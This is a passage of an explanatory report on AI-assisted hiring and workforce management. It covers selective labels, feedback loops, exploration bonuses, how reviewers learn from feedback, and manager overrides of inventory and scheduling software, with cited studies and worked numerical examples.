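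A *feedback loop* forms when the results of decisions change later recommendations. In hiring, a model scores applicants, and a recruiter uses the scores to choose whom to interview. The employer records the results and adds them to the training data. The developer retrains the model on this data, and the retrained model scores the next applicants.

Learning from hiring results works badly if the missing results differ from the recorded ones. *Selective labels* are results that exist only for the people a decision-maker selected, as an employer's hiring results do. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them.

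Many systems learn from recruiters' clicks or approvals instead of waiting for job results. Zhao and Wei point out that these signals mix together whom the system displayed, whom people liked and who was qualified. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) show how such signals can mislead. They built one model to predict whom a company's recruiters would interview and another to predict which interviewees would get the job. The recruiters' choices were easier to predict. The first model ranked an interviewed applicant above a rejected one 77% of the time, while the second ranked a successful interviewee above an unsuccessful one only 64% of the time. Yet interviewees who scored highly on the first model were no more likely to get the job.

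Approvals become even less informative once recruiters can see the recommendation. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020), screeners who judged applicants without knowing a model's recommendations agreed with its choices 60% of the time, while screeners who knew them agreed 85% of the time, excluding applicants who withdrew. A company that counted approvals as correct answers would have thought the model much better in the second case. The informed screeners may have agreed partly because the applicants already had an interview, so objecting would have changed nothing.

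### Three rounds of hiring

Suppose 1,000 people apply in each of three rounds, and 200 of them are changing careers. The employer interviews 100 people and hires ten. One in ten career changers would do the job well, the same as everyone else, but the recruiter is a little wary of them. (All the numbers are invented.)

In round one, the recruiter works without AI and shortlists 90 of the 800 people with standard careers (11%) and ten of the 200 career changers (5%). The employer trains a model on those choices. In round two, the model ranks people with standard careers higher and fills all 100 places with them. The recruiter replaces four of them with career changers. The employer then retrains the model, and in round three the recruiter makes only one such swap.

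| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations the recruiter accepts | No AI | 96% | 99% |
| Career changers on the shortlist of 100 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Career changers among the ten hires | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Over the three rounds, 60 career changers who would have done the job well applied, but the shortlists included only 15 career changers of any quality. The employer therefore missed at least 45 good career changers, while the rising acceptance rate makes the model look as if it is improving.

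Training on job performance instead would stop the model from copying the recruiter, but it wouldn't supply results for the applicants who weren't hired. The employer has performance data for 30 of its 3,000 applicants, and only one of the 30 is a career changer. If that person left after a month, the model might learn to predict that career changers fail, and later hiring rounds would add no career changers whose results could correct it.

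Statisticians often handle missing results by counting each selected person several times, to stand in for similar people who weren't selected. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains why this often fails here. In the example, one shortlisted career changer would have to represent 200 in round three, and if the recruiter had shortlisted none, there would be nobody to count.

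De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling in some of the missing results with the experts' own judgement when experts consistently decide the same way. This makes sense when they agree because they know something, as when every recruiter rejects applicants for a nursing post who have no licence, but it adds prejudice to the data when they agree because they share one.

### Why inconsistent recruiters can help

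Cowgill's own study is a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained a model on four years of applications to predict who would get a job offer. The model scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company randomly chose half of these 800 to get an interview automatically and left the rest to its usual screeners. The interviewers didn't know how each applicant had been chosen.

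Some of the automatic interviews went to people the screeners would have rejected, and 37% of them passed. Cowgill reports that this group was 14% more likely to pass than applicants whom both the model and the screeners would have chosen, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Those hired were also more productive by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, although he measured productivity by lines of code added and deleted.

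Random assignment makes this a strong test of whether the model could find good people whom the screeners missed. The exact gains are less certain because the March 2020 draft is unfinished. It leaves some comparisons blank and gives the increase in accepted offers as 15% in one place and 18% in another. The experiment didn't randomly select low-scoring applicants for interviews, so it can't show how many good people the model would have missed.

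The model did better than the screeners even though it had learned from a process they controlled and counted people who never got an interview as failures. Cowgill attributes this to the screeners' inconsistency. If they sometimes interviewed people they would normally have rejected, the company found out how those people did.

Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses which of two applicants to interview, one from a stronger group and one from a weaker group. Applicants from the stronger group pass the interview 60% of the time, and those from the weaker group 30%. Let *q* be the share of choices in which the recruiter picks the stronger group. Because the model counts everyone without an interview as a failure, it calculates a success rate of 0.6*q* for the stronger group and 0.3(1 − *q*) for the weaker one. It then always picks the group with the higher rate.

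| Recruiter picks the stronger group | Success rates the model sees (stronger, weaker) | Recruiter's picks who pass | Model's picks who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0%, 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% of the time | 12%, 24% | 36% | 30% |
| 40% of the time | 24%, 18% | 42% | 60% |

If a recruiter's bias is perfectly consistent, the model has no exceptions to learn from, so it copies the recruiter. If the bias is slightly inconsistent, the model does worse than the recruiter because it removes the lucky exceptions without learning from them. When the inconsistency is above one third, exceptions are frequent enough for the model to learn which group is stronger.

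The model would need far fewer exceptions if it learned only from people who had an interview. Its training data would then reflect the true rates of 60% and 30%, even in the middle row. Li and colleagues trained their hiring models this way to avoid confusing a recruiter's decision with the applicant's quality. But this method can't help a group that nobody interviews.

Recruiters seem to be inconsistent enough to provide some of this variation. The company Li and colleagues studied assigned applications to recruiters at random, and a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more people than one at the 25th. Cowgill reports that his model's gains came from applicants whom screeners had judged inconsistently, but his draft's section on the role of this inconsistency is empty, so that explanation is less well supported than the gains themselves.

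These accidental experiments also become rarer as recruiters follow the AI. A company that consistently applies a successful model loses the variation that made the model successful, and then has to create some on purpose.

### A bonus for uncertainty

*Exploitation* means choosing the people who look best on current evidence, and *exploration* means choosing some people to find out more. A system can combine the two by adding a bonus to an applicant's score when the model has little evidence about similar applicants.

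Suppose a model estimates a 50% success rate for a common background, based on 400 past hires, and 45% for a rare one, based on 16. The uncertainty of each estimate is its standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the estimated success rate and *n* is the number of hires:

- Common background: √(0.50 × 0.50 / 400) = 0.025
- Rare background: √(0.45 × 0.55 / 16) ≈ 0.124

Adding one standard error to each estimate gives 0.525 for the common background and 0.574 for the rare one, so the rare background now ranks first. The employer would learn more by hiring from it, although the common background is still the better choice if only the next vacancy matters.

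The bonus shrinks as results come in. If hires from the rare background keep succeeding 45% of the time, that background's score falls to equal the common one's after 28 more hires, when *n* is 44. Those 28 hires would produce about 1.4 fewer successes than 28 hires from the common background. If the true rate were 60%, the employer would have found a group with a success rate ten percentage points higher than its usual one.

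Li and colleagues tested a more elaborate version on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company rejected about 95% of applicants on their résumés and hired about 10% of those it interviewed. The researchers trained two models on applications from 2016 and 2017 and tested them on those from January 2018 to April 2019. The standard model ranked people by their predicted chance of getting the job if interviewed. The exploring model added a bonus based on how unusual an applicant's details were in the training data, with a weight of 1.96 instead of 1. At that weight, the two backgrounds above would score 0.549 and 0.694.

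Each model picked as many people as the recruiters had interviewed:

| | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic applicants among those picked | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women among those picked | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share of picks who would get the job | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

About 13% of all applicants were Black or Hispanic. The first two rows are reliable because the company had these details for every applicant. The last row is less certain because many of the people the models picked never had an interview.

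To fill that gap, the researchers counted each interviewed applicant more than once, to represent similar applicants who weren't interviewed. Suppose a model picks 100 people, 60 with common careers and 40 with unusual ones. Recruiters interviewed 30 of the 60 and hired three. They interviewed four of the 40 and hired two. Counting each of the 30 twice and each of the four ten times gives an estimated 3 × 2 + 2 × 10 = 26 hires per 100, but 20 of those 26 are based on two people.

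The method also assumes that recruiters weren't using information missing from the data to pick better applicants. Li and colleagues found some support for this assumption, since people chosen by strict recruiters were no more likely to get the job than people chosen by lenient ones.

They then looked at applicants who got an interview only because a lenient recruiter happened to read their application. Among these, about 8.5% of those with high scores from the exploring model got the job, compared with 6.3% of those with low scores. That gap could be due to chance. The models were probably better than the recruiters at predicting whom the company would hire, but an employer shouldn't expect to triple its success rate.

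The study also didn't show that exploration helped the model learn. Both models retrained after every 100 applicants, but they could learn only from people the recruiters had also interviewed, and neither clearly improved over the 16 months. But in simulations where one group of applicants became steadily better, the exploring model detected the change sooner, especially when the standard model had rarely picked that group.

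### Is it fair to explore on applicants?

An employer may pass over someone with a higher predicted chance of success and interview someone else to learn about them. Neither person agreed to take part in an experiment, and most of the benefit goes to the employer and to future applicants.

A model without exploration keeps rejecting people because the employer has little data about their background, which they can't fix themselves. This is a good reason to explore, but it doesn't help the person who loses an interview as a result. An employer can avoid that loss by adding interviews, as the company in Cowgill's study did. It can also limit exploration to the interview stage, so that everyone still has to meet the same standard to get the job.

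The legal objection is stronger when the bonus depends on a protected trait such as race. In US law, treating applicants differently because of such a trait is *disparate treatment*. The main version of the exploring model used race, ethnicity and gender to predict success and to calculate the bonus. Asian applicants got smaller bonuses because most applicants were Asian. They made up 43% of the model's picks, compared with 57% of the recruiters'. An employer using this version would give people different chances partly because of their race.

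Li and colleagues therefore tested a version without those details. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 14% of its picks, still more than the recruiters' 9.4%, and the estimated share who would get the job fell only slightly. But this version lost about two-thirds of the main version's increase in Black and Hispanic applicants. The model's inputs still included details related to race, such as where someone had studied, so removing the traits reduces the legal risk but may not end it.

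The researchers also tried a quota, which made the standard model pick from each group in proportion to its share of applicants. Only about 10% of those picks would have got the job, no better than the recruiters' picks. The quota applied to each batch of 100 applicants, so the model had to pick about one Black or Hispanic person from every batch, however strong or weak it was. A quota over a longer period might have worked better. A bonus is more flexible and shrinks as evidence builds up, so it doesn't guarantee any group a place.

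### Which result to use, and when to retrain

Results that arrive quickly tend to reveal less about the job:

| Result | When the employer knows it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter's click or approval | The same day | Copies the recruiter, or the AI that the recruiter followed |
| Candidate's reply, used at Jobindex | Days | Measures interest in the job |
| Interview result or job offer | Weeks | Depends on the interviewers' judgement |
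| Still employed after six months | Six months | People also leave for unrelated reasons |
| Performance rating | Often a year | Few records, and managers may be biased |

Li and colleagues trained their models to predict hiring. Training on job performance would have been difficult because only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in their training data had a performance rating. Among 180 workers with ratings, those the recruiters would have favoured were less likely to get the top rating, while the two hiring models' scores had no clear relationship with it. The sample is small and unusual, but it gives no reason to assume that a model that predicts hiring also predicts good work. An employer could train a model on interview results, which arrive quickly, and check each year whether high scorers also stay longer and perform better.

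Delayed results can distort the data as well as slow its collection. Suppose an employer hires ten people in March and counts anyone who stays six months as a success. If three have left by June and the employer retrains the model then on the known results, the data will contain three failures and no successes, even if the other seven all stay. The employer can avoid this by waiting until the whole group has reached six months, or by using a statistical method that accounts for people who are still employed.

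Retraining every 100 applicants, as in the study, is too often for most employers. With ten hires, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so a model that gives the latest round much weight would mostly be fitting chance variation. Retraining makes more sense after enough new results have arrived or the job has changed. The employer should then compare the old and new models on applicants that neither was trained on, rather than by how many recommendations recruiters accept.

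For each applicant, the record should include the model's version and score, whether the recruiter saw the score before deciding, and whether the person got an interview through exploration. The employer can then separate independent judgements from those the AI influenced. If the employer chose people for exploration at random, it should also record each person's chance of being chosen, which makes later corrections for missing results more reliable.

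Exploration is slow for small employers. If the employer in the three-round example reserved ten interviews per round for career changers, it would interview 30 of them and hire about three. The estimated success rate would be 10%, with a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, which is too imprecise to show whether career changers do better or worse than other applicants. Several employers hiring for the same job could learn faster by pooling their results, if they agree on what counts as success.

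## How can reviewers find out whether their judgements are right?

A recruiter sees only a handful of results each year, while an employer can retrain a model on thousands of past ones. In experiments, people who promptly learned whether an AI was right changed how much they relied on it, but their decisions improved much less. Hiring rarely provides such feedback, so an employer that wants its reviewers to learn has to create it, mainly by testing them on cases with known answers and interviewing a random sample of rejected applicants.

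By the time a new hire has succeeded or failed, the recruiter may have forgotten why the application looked promising. The result also depends partly on how the manager treats the person. A manager who argued for a candidate may give her the best clients and more of his time. If she does well, he will credit his own judgement, although the runner-up might have done just as well with the same help.

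Recruiters also learn the results of too few overrides to tell whether their judgement is good. Suppose 40% of a recruiter's overrides are right, so they do more harm than good. To estimate that figure to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, the employer needs known results for about 0.4 × 0.6 × (1.96 / 0.10)² ≈ 92 overrides. If the recruiter learns four results a year, collecting that many would take 23 years.

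### What feedback changes

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to distrust an AI that keeps misleading them. In the first of four experiments, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions by text with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to defend a particular answer. In the first four chats, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant, and participants learned the correct answer after each chat. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's answer to a question they had felt unsure about.

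Participants switched to the AI's answer 95% of the time if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. Chance alone would have produced about 40%. Participants' estimates of how often the AI was wrong were roughly accurate, so they had noticed its errors, but many still gave way to its arguments.

The paper's summary reports that, with feedback, people followed a previously helpful AI 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the AI's record made no reliable difference. No employer would knowingly use a tool that is always wrong, so recruiters would have a much less obvious pattern to notice than these students did.

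People who get no feedback may judge an AI by how often it agrees with them, according to a study by Lu and Yin cited in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021). *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar pattern. After the AI contradicted a firmly held belief, participants changed their estimate on the next task in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise, although the evidence was mixed once the researchers controlled for other factors. A recruiter who judges software by agreement will trust it when it makes the same mistakes they do and distrust it when it could correct them.

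Ahn and colleagues' own experiments measured what feedback does to accuracy. They asked 1,511 online participants to estimate the chance that couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants first judged each couple alone, then saw the estimate of a model that was about 79% accurate and could revise their own. Some then learned what the couple had decided. The researchers measured reliance as

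weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − AI's estimate).

Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI say 80% and settles on 70% has moved three-quarters of the way, a weight of 0.75.

Feedback raised the weight participants gave the AI's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It reduced their errors by only about 0.16 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.05 in the other, where the difference could be due to chance. Feedback also made participants more erratic: they went beyond the AI's estimate in 21% of cases, compared with 8% without feedback, and moved away from it in 7%, compared with 3%. Their trust dropped after they followed advice that turned out worse than their own first guess. Recruiters could easily overreact in the same way when one recommended hire quits.

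People may also seem not to react to feedback. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each did 30 tasks with an AI. After every task, participants learned whether the AI had been right and reported how accurate they expected it to be. They left their estimate unchanged in 67.3% of cases.

This doesn't prove that they failed to learn, because people may round their answers or change their minds too little to report it. Small changes are often reasonable, too. In the study's benchmark, a person who starts with an expected accuracy of *p* and treats that belief as worth *S* past cases should, after *c* successes and *f* failures, expect an accuracy of

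(*Sp* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*).

If *p* is 80% and *S* is 10, one success should raise the estimate to 82% and one failure should lower it to 73%. If *S* is 100, one failure should lower it only to 79%. An experienced recruiter should therefore hardly react to a single result. They would probably learn more from totals over many cases, broken down by type of applicant, but none of these experiments tested that kind of feedback.

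### When an update makes the old lessons wrong

A reviewer's knowledge of where a tool makes mistakes can become outdated as soon as the developer updates the model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied this with a game in which online workers labelled 150 boxes as defective or not. An AI that was right 80% of the time suggested each label. Workers gained 4 cents for accepting a correct suggestion and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer worked out for them, which earned nothing. Accepting every suggestion also earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning which boxes the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

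After 75 boxes, some workers got an updated AI that was right 85% of the time. They did better than workers who kept the old, less accurate AI if the update made only some of the old mistakes, such as those on small blue squares, but worse if it made new kinds of mistakes.

The same thing could happen with the 1,000 applications from the deferral example. The recruiter has learned that the old tool misjudges career changers and people with foreign qualifications, and so decides those 200 cases personally. The errors below are invented:

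| Type of application | Number | Old tool's errors | New tool's errors | Recruiter's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CV | 700 | 35 | 42 | 70 |
| Career change or foreign qualification | 200 | 70 | 10 | 30 |
| CV with very little detail | 100 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 97 | 145 |

The recruiter's habit cuts the total from 150 errors to 110 with the old tool, but raises it from 97 to 117 with the new one. Although the new tool is five percentage points more accurate, the recruiter and tool together are slightly less accurate than before, because the recruiter is now replacing good decisions with worse ones.

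Developers can measure this risk with a *compatibility score*, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new models ranked cases better, but their compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%. Penalising new errors during training raised the scores, and the first gains came with little loss of accuracy.

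Telling reviewers about an update may not be enough, because they also need to know where the new errors are. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and a simple notice helped to restore trust after failures. Before switching, an employer can run both versions on the same past applications and show its reviewers the cases where the verdict changed.

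### A feedback system an employer could run

The parts below measure different things, and the evidence for them varies. Nobody in the research discussed here has tested the whole system in hiring.

| Part | What it measures | What it misses | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the recommendation, first judgement, final decision and reason | How often the AI changes the reviewer's mind | Who was right | Judging first reduced overreliance in a nutrition experiment; the log is recommended practice |
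| Known-answer cases in the normal queue | How many errors reviewers catch and how much good advice they spoil | Kinds of error nobody thought to include | Experiments support prompt feedback, but not with planted hiring cases |
| Blind second review of a sample | How consistent reviewers are | Errors that both reviewers make | Recommended practice |
| Interviews with random rejected applicants | How many good applicants the process loses | Whatever the interview misjudges | Standard statistics; one field experiment randomly interviewed high scorers |
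| Later results for overridden and accepted cases | Whether exceptions turn out well | People nobody hired | Field data from 15 firms, not an experiment |
| Selection rates by group | Whether review widens or narrows gaps | Why a gap exists | Recommended practice |
| Applicants' corrections and appeals | Specific mistakes | People who don't complain | Recommended practice |

The employer can use the log to calculate the weight of advice for scores, or to count how often a reviewer's yes becomes a no after they see the AI's answer. Once the right answer is known, the employer can sort each case by whether the AI was right and whether the reviewer followed it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time, and overrides were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Adding more detail to the advice raised appropriate reliance from 61.8% to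 66.9%, but only because people accepted more correct advice. They didn't detectably improve at catching errors, which the overall figure alone wouldn't show.

An employer can test reviewers with cases where the right answer is known, such as applications where the AI's assessment contains a factual mistake, like missing a licence listed on page two. Reviewers should know that such tests exist and see the answer immediately after deciding, as airport screeners do when they are tested with fake weapons. Employers can also use past hires as test cases, but these leave out everyone the employer rejected.

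The test should include correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer sees 20 of each, catches 12 of the errors and wrongly changes two of the correct recommendations. The reviewer ends up with 30 right out of 40, up from 20 without review. But if the real tool is 85% accurate, the same rates over 1,000 applications would fix 90 errors and create 85. The employer should adjust the results to the tool's real error rate before deciding whether review is worth the time. It also shouldn't rank individual reviewers on so few cases, because catching 12 out of 20 errors is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 81%.

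In a blind second review, the second person sees neither the AI's verdict nor the first person's. A high rate of agreement between the two people can be misleading when almost all applicants get the same verdict. If two reviewers each reject 90% of applicants at random, they will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. If they actually agree 85% of the time, they have achieved only (85 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 17%, of the possible improvement on chance. Statisticians call this figure Cohen's kappa. A low value shows that the criteria are unclear or that reviewers apply them differently, but a high one could mean that the reviewers share a prejudice.

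Later results are harder to interpret. When a manager overrides the tool to reject someone, there is no later result to check. Suppose an employer hires 40 people against the tool's advice and 28 stay for six months (70%), while 160 of the 200 hired on its advice do (80%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 25 points worse to five points better, so the overrides may have done no harm. The overrides are justified if the people hired as exceptions do better than the people the manager passed over for them, even if they do worse than those hired on the tool's advice. Hoffman's team compared exceptions with the people passed over.

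Employers should measure selection rates for each group at every step. If the software shortlists 12% of male applicants and 8% of female applicants, and the final shortlist after review includes 11% and 9.5%, the reviewers have narrowed the gap. The employer then has to check whether the interviews widen it again.

Appeals can reveal facts that no reviewer had, but they can't give an error rate. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so if 12 of the 900 rejected applicants appeal and six are right, the tool hasn't necessarily misjudged half of the 900. But if five of those six have foreign qualifications, the employer should recheck the other applicants who have them. The European Union paper recommends easy ways to appeal and anonymous reporting of suspected bias. It also suggests telling people how their feedback changed the system, which might encourage others to report mistakes.

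### Interviewing 45 of the 900

Suppose the employer draws 45 of the 900 rejected applicants at random, interviews them and finds that nine pass. The estimated rate of wrong rejection is 9/45 = 20%. Its standard error is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 45) ≈ 0.060,

so the 95% interval is 20% ± 1.96 × 6.0 points, or roughly 8% to 32%. Among the 900, that means about 180 people who would have passed, and plausibly anywhere from 75 to 285.

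Halving the interval takes four times as many interviews, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. With 180 interviews and the same pass rate, the interval would be about 14% to 26%. Since 180 is a fifth of everyone rejected, correcting for the small group reduces the number needed to about 157. For many employers, 45 interviews are enough to decide whether they have a problem worth investigating. Even if none of the 45 passed, the true rate could be about 6%, or nearly 60 people.

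The result depends on how accurate the interview is. If it passes 80% of suitable people and 10% of unsuitable ones, a 20% pass rate means that only about 14% were suitable: (20 − 10) / (80 − 10). Interviewers should also see the 45 rejected applicants mixed in with shortlisted ones, without knowing who is who. Otherwise, they may look for reasons to confirm the rejection.

Reviewers can judge how well the software ranks people by comparing the 20% pass rate among rejected applicants with the pass rate on the shortlist. With only 100 interview places, the employer has to turn away some good applicants however well the software ranks them. If 60% of the shortlist passes, the software is sorting people usefully, even though the 900 rejected applicants include more good ones than the shortlist does. Choosing people at random would have worked just as well if only 20% of the shortlist passes.

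The employer may want to sample more heavily where it expects more mistakes, but it then has to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose it rejected 900 applicants, 200 of them career changers. It interviews 25 of the career changers, of whom ten pass, and 20 of the other 700, of whom two pass. The estimated pass rate for all 900 is (200 × 40% + 700 × 10%) / 900, or about 17%, compared with 27% in the unweighted sample.

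The European Union paper warns that sampling finds errors only after the decision and does nothing for people outside the sample. An employer that finds a high error rate should therefore reopen the other rejections while it still has vacancies. The 45 must also have a real chance of a job, since it would be unfair to take up their time only to test the software.

### Who needs the results

Reviewers should see their own test results at once and totals for the whole team every few months. But they usually can't change the model, the job criteria or their own workload, so other people need the results as well:

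- Whoever controls the tool needs its errors by type of application, and the authority to move the cut-off, demand a fix from the vendor or switch the tool off.
- Whoever sets the job criteria needs the interview results, upheld appeals and disagreements between reviewers. If rejected applicants keep passing the interview without a qualification the advertisement requires, this person can remove the requirement.
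- Whoever sets the workload needs the time spent per case and the errors missed by hour of the day, and must be able to reduce the number of cases.

The pattern of errors helps show who should act. If every reviewer misses the same planted mistake, the screen probably hides the evidence. If one reviewer misses it, that person may need coaching. If misses cluster at the end of long sessions, the workload is a more likely cause than a lack of ability. Employers need this routine feedback even where the law requires an audit.

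None of these people should score reviewers on how often they agree with the AI. If the tool is 85% accurate, a reviewer who accepts everything scores 100% and catches no errors, while a perfect reviewer scores only 85%. Reviewers who fear a low score will also stop recording disagreement, so the employer would lose those warning signs. Zhao and Wei, discussing the use of human judgements to evaluate recruitment AI, point out that agreement between people doesn't prove an answer is right either.

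Setting a target for overrides would be no better, because a reviewer could meet it by overturning cases at random, and with this tool 85% of those overrides would be wrong. Scoring reviewers on cases with known answers is fairer, provided that overturning a correct recommendation counts against them as well as missing a wrong one.

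## Do the findings carry over to scheduling, appraisal and dismissal?

A recruiter may wait months to learn how one hire turned out, whereas a call-centre manager can see each employee's results every evening. Managers of existing staff therefore have a better chance to learn when an AI is wrong. Even so, buyers at a car-parts retailer lowered profits on average when they overrode an automated tool, which matches the finding from hiring that overrides tend to make results worse. Their overrides did raise profits for new products. In appraisal, AI feedback improved employees' work more than managers' feedback did, but the gain was smaller when employees knew the feedback came from an AI. Dismissal has been the subject of court cases but no comparable experiment.

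### What changes once someone has the job

A manager who has worked with someone for two years knows things that aren't on a CV, such as who calms angry customers and who has been covering for a sick colleague. This knowledge can make it worthwhile for the manager to override an AI system's recommendation, but friendships and grudges can make the override worse.

Employees can also dispute their scores. An applicant rarely finds out what the software recorded, but an employee who sees a low score can point out that it covers a week when she was on leave. This helps only if someone listens before the score has consequences, but the same software may record what people do, score it and trigger a sanction. If a faulty headset makes an employee look idle, her score falls and she may get a warning. A reviewer who only checks the warning against the score will miss the error, because both come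 from the same faulty record.

Missing results are less of a problem in appraisal than in hiring, because the employer can see how everyone performs afterwards. The problem returns in dismissal. The employer sees how the people it kept perform but never learns how the people it dismissed would have performed, so a manager will notice when keeping someone was a mistake but not when dismissing someone was.

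*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. About 90% of US firms used at least one software tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. These figures cover ordinary rule-based software as well as AI. Managers often thought the tools improved their decisions, but 28% were concerned about unclear accountability for wrong decisions, 27% that they couldn't easily follow the tools' logic, and 27% that the tools didn't adequately protect workers' health. The survey can't show whether decisions improved, and it didn't include the staff they manage.

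### Overriding a stock tool

The best experiments on managers' overrides are about inventory, but they are relevant to scheduling because in both cases software forecasts demand and a person with local knowledge can change the plan.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a US retailer whose software flagged slow-selling car parts for removal from particular stores. The company's buyers, called merchants, could keep a flagged part, and they did so more than half the time, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). In a 12-month trial, the company randomly chose about 15% of stores for each part and followed the software there. It followed the merchants in the other stores.

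The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, measured for each flagged part in each store rather than for whole stores. Overrides raised profitability for parts that were new to the market, by more than 23% according to George Mason University, but lowered it for mature and declining parts, which made up most of the range.

The software forecasts demand partly from past sales, and a new part has none. Merchants can ask their suppliers instead. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually goes to a dealership, and manufacturers that supply dealerships see which parts the dealerships order. The researchers learned from interviews that merchants and suppliers often share such information. They didn't vary what the merchants knew, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

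In hiring, the closest equivalent to a new part is a newly created job. The managers who got worse results by overruling a job test were filling a long-established, low-skilled job, which is more like a mature part. If the comparison holds, employers should give managers more freedom to overrule tests when filling new jobs than when filling established ones.

### Correcting the forecast instead of the decision

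A later experiment by some of the same researchers had the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants at a spare-parts chain change the demand forecast before the software used it to set stock levels. Profitability was 4.92% higher than when the software used the unadjusted forecast. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants.

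The researchers show when such changes make a forecast more accurate. Let *ε* be the software's error on a product and *η* the amount by which the merchant changes the forecast. The variance of the remaining error is

var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2cov(*ε*, *η*).

The last term, the covariance, is negative when merchants lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. But their changes also add variation of their own, which is the middle term. Merchants reduce the variance only if their changes cancel more of the software's error than they add. In the experiment, var(*η*) was about 2,361 and the covariance about −2,065, so the variance fell by 2 × 2,065 − 2,361, or roughly 1,770. A merchant who knows something useful can still make forecasts worse by changing too many of them without good reason.

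Merchants again helped most with new products, where they cut the average squared error from 5.98 to 2.35. On established products, the error hardly changed (2.26 without them and 2.25 with them). Kesavan and colleagues also ranked products by the previous year's gross margin. The top tenth accounted for 66% of the net profit gain from merchants' changes and the top fifth for 97%, while the changes reduced profits in three of the lower tenths. Merchants didn't concentrate on the products where they could help most. Among established products, they changed the forecast for 82% of those with high margins and 79% of those with low margins.

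The researchers estimate that letting merchants change only the top 30% would have produced about 7% more benefit than letting them change everything, with less than a third of the reviewing. An employer with limited reviewing time could similarly spend it where people's changes have improved results before, rather than spreading it evenly.

Together, the two experiments suggest that people help more by correcting the software's data than by overriding its decisions. But the experiments involved different decisions, and neither compared the two methods directly. If the idea is right, a store manager who hears about a street festival should enter the extra customers expected and let the software rebuild the rota instead of changing it by hand.

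### Changing an automated rota

There is much less evidence about rotas themselves. Kwon (2024), in *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, includes a study with Raman and Tamayo of how managers can raise productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff. This is encouraging, but the three researchers' work on scheduling was still a working paper in 2026, according to the reference list of *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*.

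A more widely told example is Belk, a US department-store chain. UNC Kenan-Flagler (2015), the business school where Kesavan works, reports that Belk's gross profits rose 2% within a few months of the chain starting to override automated schedules about half the time. There was no comparison group, so the rise could have come from a good season or any other change in those months.

The choice of performance measure matters more for schedules than for stock, because employees react to their hours. In another chapter, Kwon and Raman argue that inconsistent schedules may match staffing to demand more closely but also make people late or absent more often. Software that measures only the match with demand would miss the lateness and absence. A manager who overrode it to keep everyone's hours steady would then seem to be making bad decisions, even if the store ran better.

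Managers also override software for reasons unrelated to better knowledge. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), the abstract of a field experiment, describes store managers who kept postponing orders the software recommended and rushed to place orders it didn't.

Too much work can have the same effect. At the fashion chain Zara, most managers were more likely to depart from the software's price recommendations when they had too many to check, according to a summary by the business school IESE of Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics*. Overloaded recruiters are tempted to accept the software's recommendations, perhaps because they can do so with one click, whereas managers may find it easier to leave a price alone than to change it. Employers that want to predict what overworked reviewers will do should therefore check what happens to a recommendation when the reviewer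 takes no action.

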